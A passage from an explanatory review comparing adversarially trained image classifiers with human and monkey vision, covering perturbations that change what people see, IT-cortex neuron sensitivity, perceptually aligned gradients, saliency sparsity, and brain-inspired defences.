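These may not all be adversarial examples, because the perturbation may have changed the true class. A perturbation of length 30 can change every colour value by 77 levels in a square of 57 by 57 pixels, a quarter of the image's width, which an attacker could use to paste in a small second animal. Gaziv and colleagues showed that blending in a photograph of the target category had no effect at the same length, so the robust network's perturbations are an unusually efficient way to change what people see. But if nine people in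 ten no longer see the original animal, it is hard to call their answer a mistake. Bartoldson and colleagues met the same problem at the standard CIFAR-10 budget.

### Single neurons in a monkey

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, attacked individual sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. They couldn't compute gradients through the brain, so they fitted a robust network to recordings from 21 sites and used PGD on the network to generate adversarial images. They showed the monkey each image for 100 milliseconds, used its responses to improve the fit, and repeated this over six days. At a perturbation length of 1, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

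Guo and colleagues compared neurons with network units by dividing the largest change in a response by its usual variation across unmodified images. The monkey's sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units in the last hidden layer of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than those of two adversarially trained networks. The sites' true sensitivity can only be higher, because the fitted network modelled them imperfectly. A perturbation of length 2.5, less than 2 levels per colour value, was typically enough to make a site respond to its least preferred category as strongly as to its most preferred.

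Guo and colleagues ask how vision can seem so robust when its neurons are this sensitive. Either behaviour is less robust than it looks, or the brain corrects the errors by combining many neurons or at a later stage. The recordings can't show which explanation is right, because each perturbation targeted only one site. Changing what the monkey sees might require an image that causes errors in many neurons at once.

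### Gradients that people recognise

Robust networks also resemble human vision in a way they weren't trained to. The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels looks like noise in a standard network, but in an adversarially trained one it highlights parts of the object that matter to people.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found a related difference inside the networks. They changed one photograph, $x_1$, until a network's last hidden layer responded to it almost exactly as it did to an unrelated photograph, $x_2$. This is the procedure Ilyas and colleagues used to build their robust training set. The result still looks like $x_1$ if the network is a standard one, but looks like $x_2$ if the network is robust. With a robust network, this holds even when the starting image is random noise or when $x_2$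 belongs to a class that was not in the training data.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the gradients by robustness off the data manifold. Suppose that an output has gradient $g$, and split $g$ into a part along the manifold and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it. Small random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the output by an average squared amount of $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$. If we keep only the part of the noise that leads off the manifold, the amount is $\sigma^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. The ratio is

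$$\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

A network therefore ignores off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold.

That is close to a restatement, and the harder question is why robust training shrinks $g_{\text{off}}$. Srinivas and colleagues give an informal argument. A penalty on the gradient applies equally in all directions, but the network needs some slope along the manifold to tell the classes apart. Training can remove slope in other directions without reducing accuracy on natural images.

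Their experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fit this argument. As they increased the weight on robustness, sensitivity off the manifold fell first while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. With still more weight, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients were most human-like at intermediate weights, judged by their similarity to the directions that make the picture more probable according to an image generator.

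A gradient can lie along the manifold without looking meaningful, for instance if it follows the background. Srinivas and colleagues therefore suggest that a meaningful gradient also has to stay within the parts of the image that reveal the class. When they added an uninformative letter "A" to pictures of digits, a robust network was relatively less sensitive to noise on the letter than a standard network. They did not prove that robust training must have this effect, and they could only estimate the manifold, using an autoencoder.

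A defence whose gradients look very meaningful to people is not necessarily robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined one such defence. AutoAttack succeeded on at most 52% of CIFAR-100 images, but an attack adapted to the defence succeeded on more than 85%.

### Why the saliency maps are sparse

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects a network's output, often by plotting the gradient. After adversarial training, these maps are close to zero over most of the image. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, attribute this to the norm used to limit the attack. Training against small $L_\infty$ attacks penalises the sum of the gradient's absolute values, as it does with the weights of a linear classifier. For example, the gradients $(3,4)$ and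 $(5,0)$ both have length 5, but their sums are 7 and 5. The penalty therefore favours the second, which is nonzero at only one pixel.

Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks and two classes. As the numbers of examples and neurons grow and the budget shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects, from among the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises the average of this sum over the data plus a measure of the network's complexity. The theorem covers a variant of adversarial training, requires a penalty on large weights that shrinks in step with the budget, and assumes that training finds the best solution. In experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, larger $L_\infty$ budgets also gave sparser gradients, but $L_2$ training did not.

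Sparsity and human-likeness seem to be separate effects. Engstrom and colleagues used $L_2$ training and still obtained recognisable images. Gaziv and colleagues found that networks trained against $L_2$ attacks were much better at steering people's answers than those trained against $L_\infty$ attacks.

### Building biological vision into networks

Veerabadran and colleagues offer three possible reasons why people resist perturbations that fool standard networks. People learn from much richer experience than labelled photographs, use vision for many tasks, and represent the objects in a scene in three dimensions. The paper cites studies in which training on more data or on several tasks at once made networks more robust. More data alone is not enough, however, since Ramanaik and colleagues could degrade the descriptions that large image-text models produced with pixel changes of little more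 than one level.

Another candidate is the eye's uneven resolution. People see sharply in less than 1% of their visual field, so they would not see an attack that needs fine detail elsewhere. In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah and Raj (2023) built this into networks by adding noise to each image, then applying blur and colour loss that increased with distance from a chosen point. They trained ordinary residual networks on these images and tested them with a 25-step white-box attack from the AutoAttack family. Accuracy on perturbed images, including ordinary corruptions, was 12 to 25 points higher than for an unmodified network. Adversarial training still protected better against attacks, but less well against severe corruptions.

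Blur in peripheral vision is unlikely to be the main reason people resist adversarial examples. Elsayed and colleagues included this blur in the networks they attacked, and people with time to look around an image can see every part of it sharply.

Neurons also respond slightly differently each time the same image is shown. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that similar randomness makes networks less vulnerable but somewhat reduces their accuracy on clean images. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) combined noise with models of the connections between cells in the retina. Its three models kept 76%, 70% and 79% accuracy under a single gradient-sign step, and 83%, 69% and 85% under PGD. PGD should be the stronger attack, so if the budgets were equal, the higher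 accuracy of the first and third models under PGD is a warning sign of hidden gradients.

The role of feedback is harder to assess. The visual cortex has many more feedback than feedforward connections, while most image networks pass information in one direction only. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback may protect people who have time to use it. Gaziv and colleagues found that the effect of altered images on people stayed the same across viewing times. This counts against the suggestion, but only weakly, because they showed no pattern after the image to interrupt processing.

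*Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (2020) reports that feedback made a convolutional network more robust, and that combining feedback with adversarial training worked better than adversarial training alone. But according to *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024), some brain-inspired networks withstood black-box attacks but failed under white-box ones, and researchers tested another only with transferred perturbations. The 2024 paper's own feedback networks did about as well as adversarially trained ones under white-box attacks. Feedback networks repeat their calculations many times, which can hide gradients, so these results need to be tested with attacks designed to get around that.

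### The attack nobody can run on a person

Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to an image, so every perturbation in these experiments came from a network. The experiments therefore tested people only against transfer attacks, and robust networks also look strong under those. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that small perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 almost never fooled a robust one, but that PGD with full access to robust networks fooled them far more often. People could likewise still have weaknesses of their own, even if perturbations from standard networks don't affect them.

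Tolerance of random noise is no better evidence. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people withstand noise up to a length of 30, which is a standard deviation of 0.077 per colour value. Suppose someone misread one in a million noisy copies of a photograph because of the image itself, not a slip of attention. By the isoperimetric inequality, at least half of the noisy copies would then lie within 0.37 of an image that this person would misread, which is about 1% of the noise's length. No experiment with random noise could show people enough pictures to rule out such a low error rate.

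People can still identify the object in most attacked photographs, so the images contain enough information for a classifier to be, in principle, far more robust than today's best networks. But this doesn't show that any system, including the brain, would keep answering correctly if an attacker could use its gradients to design the attack.
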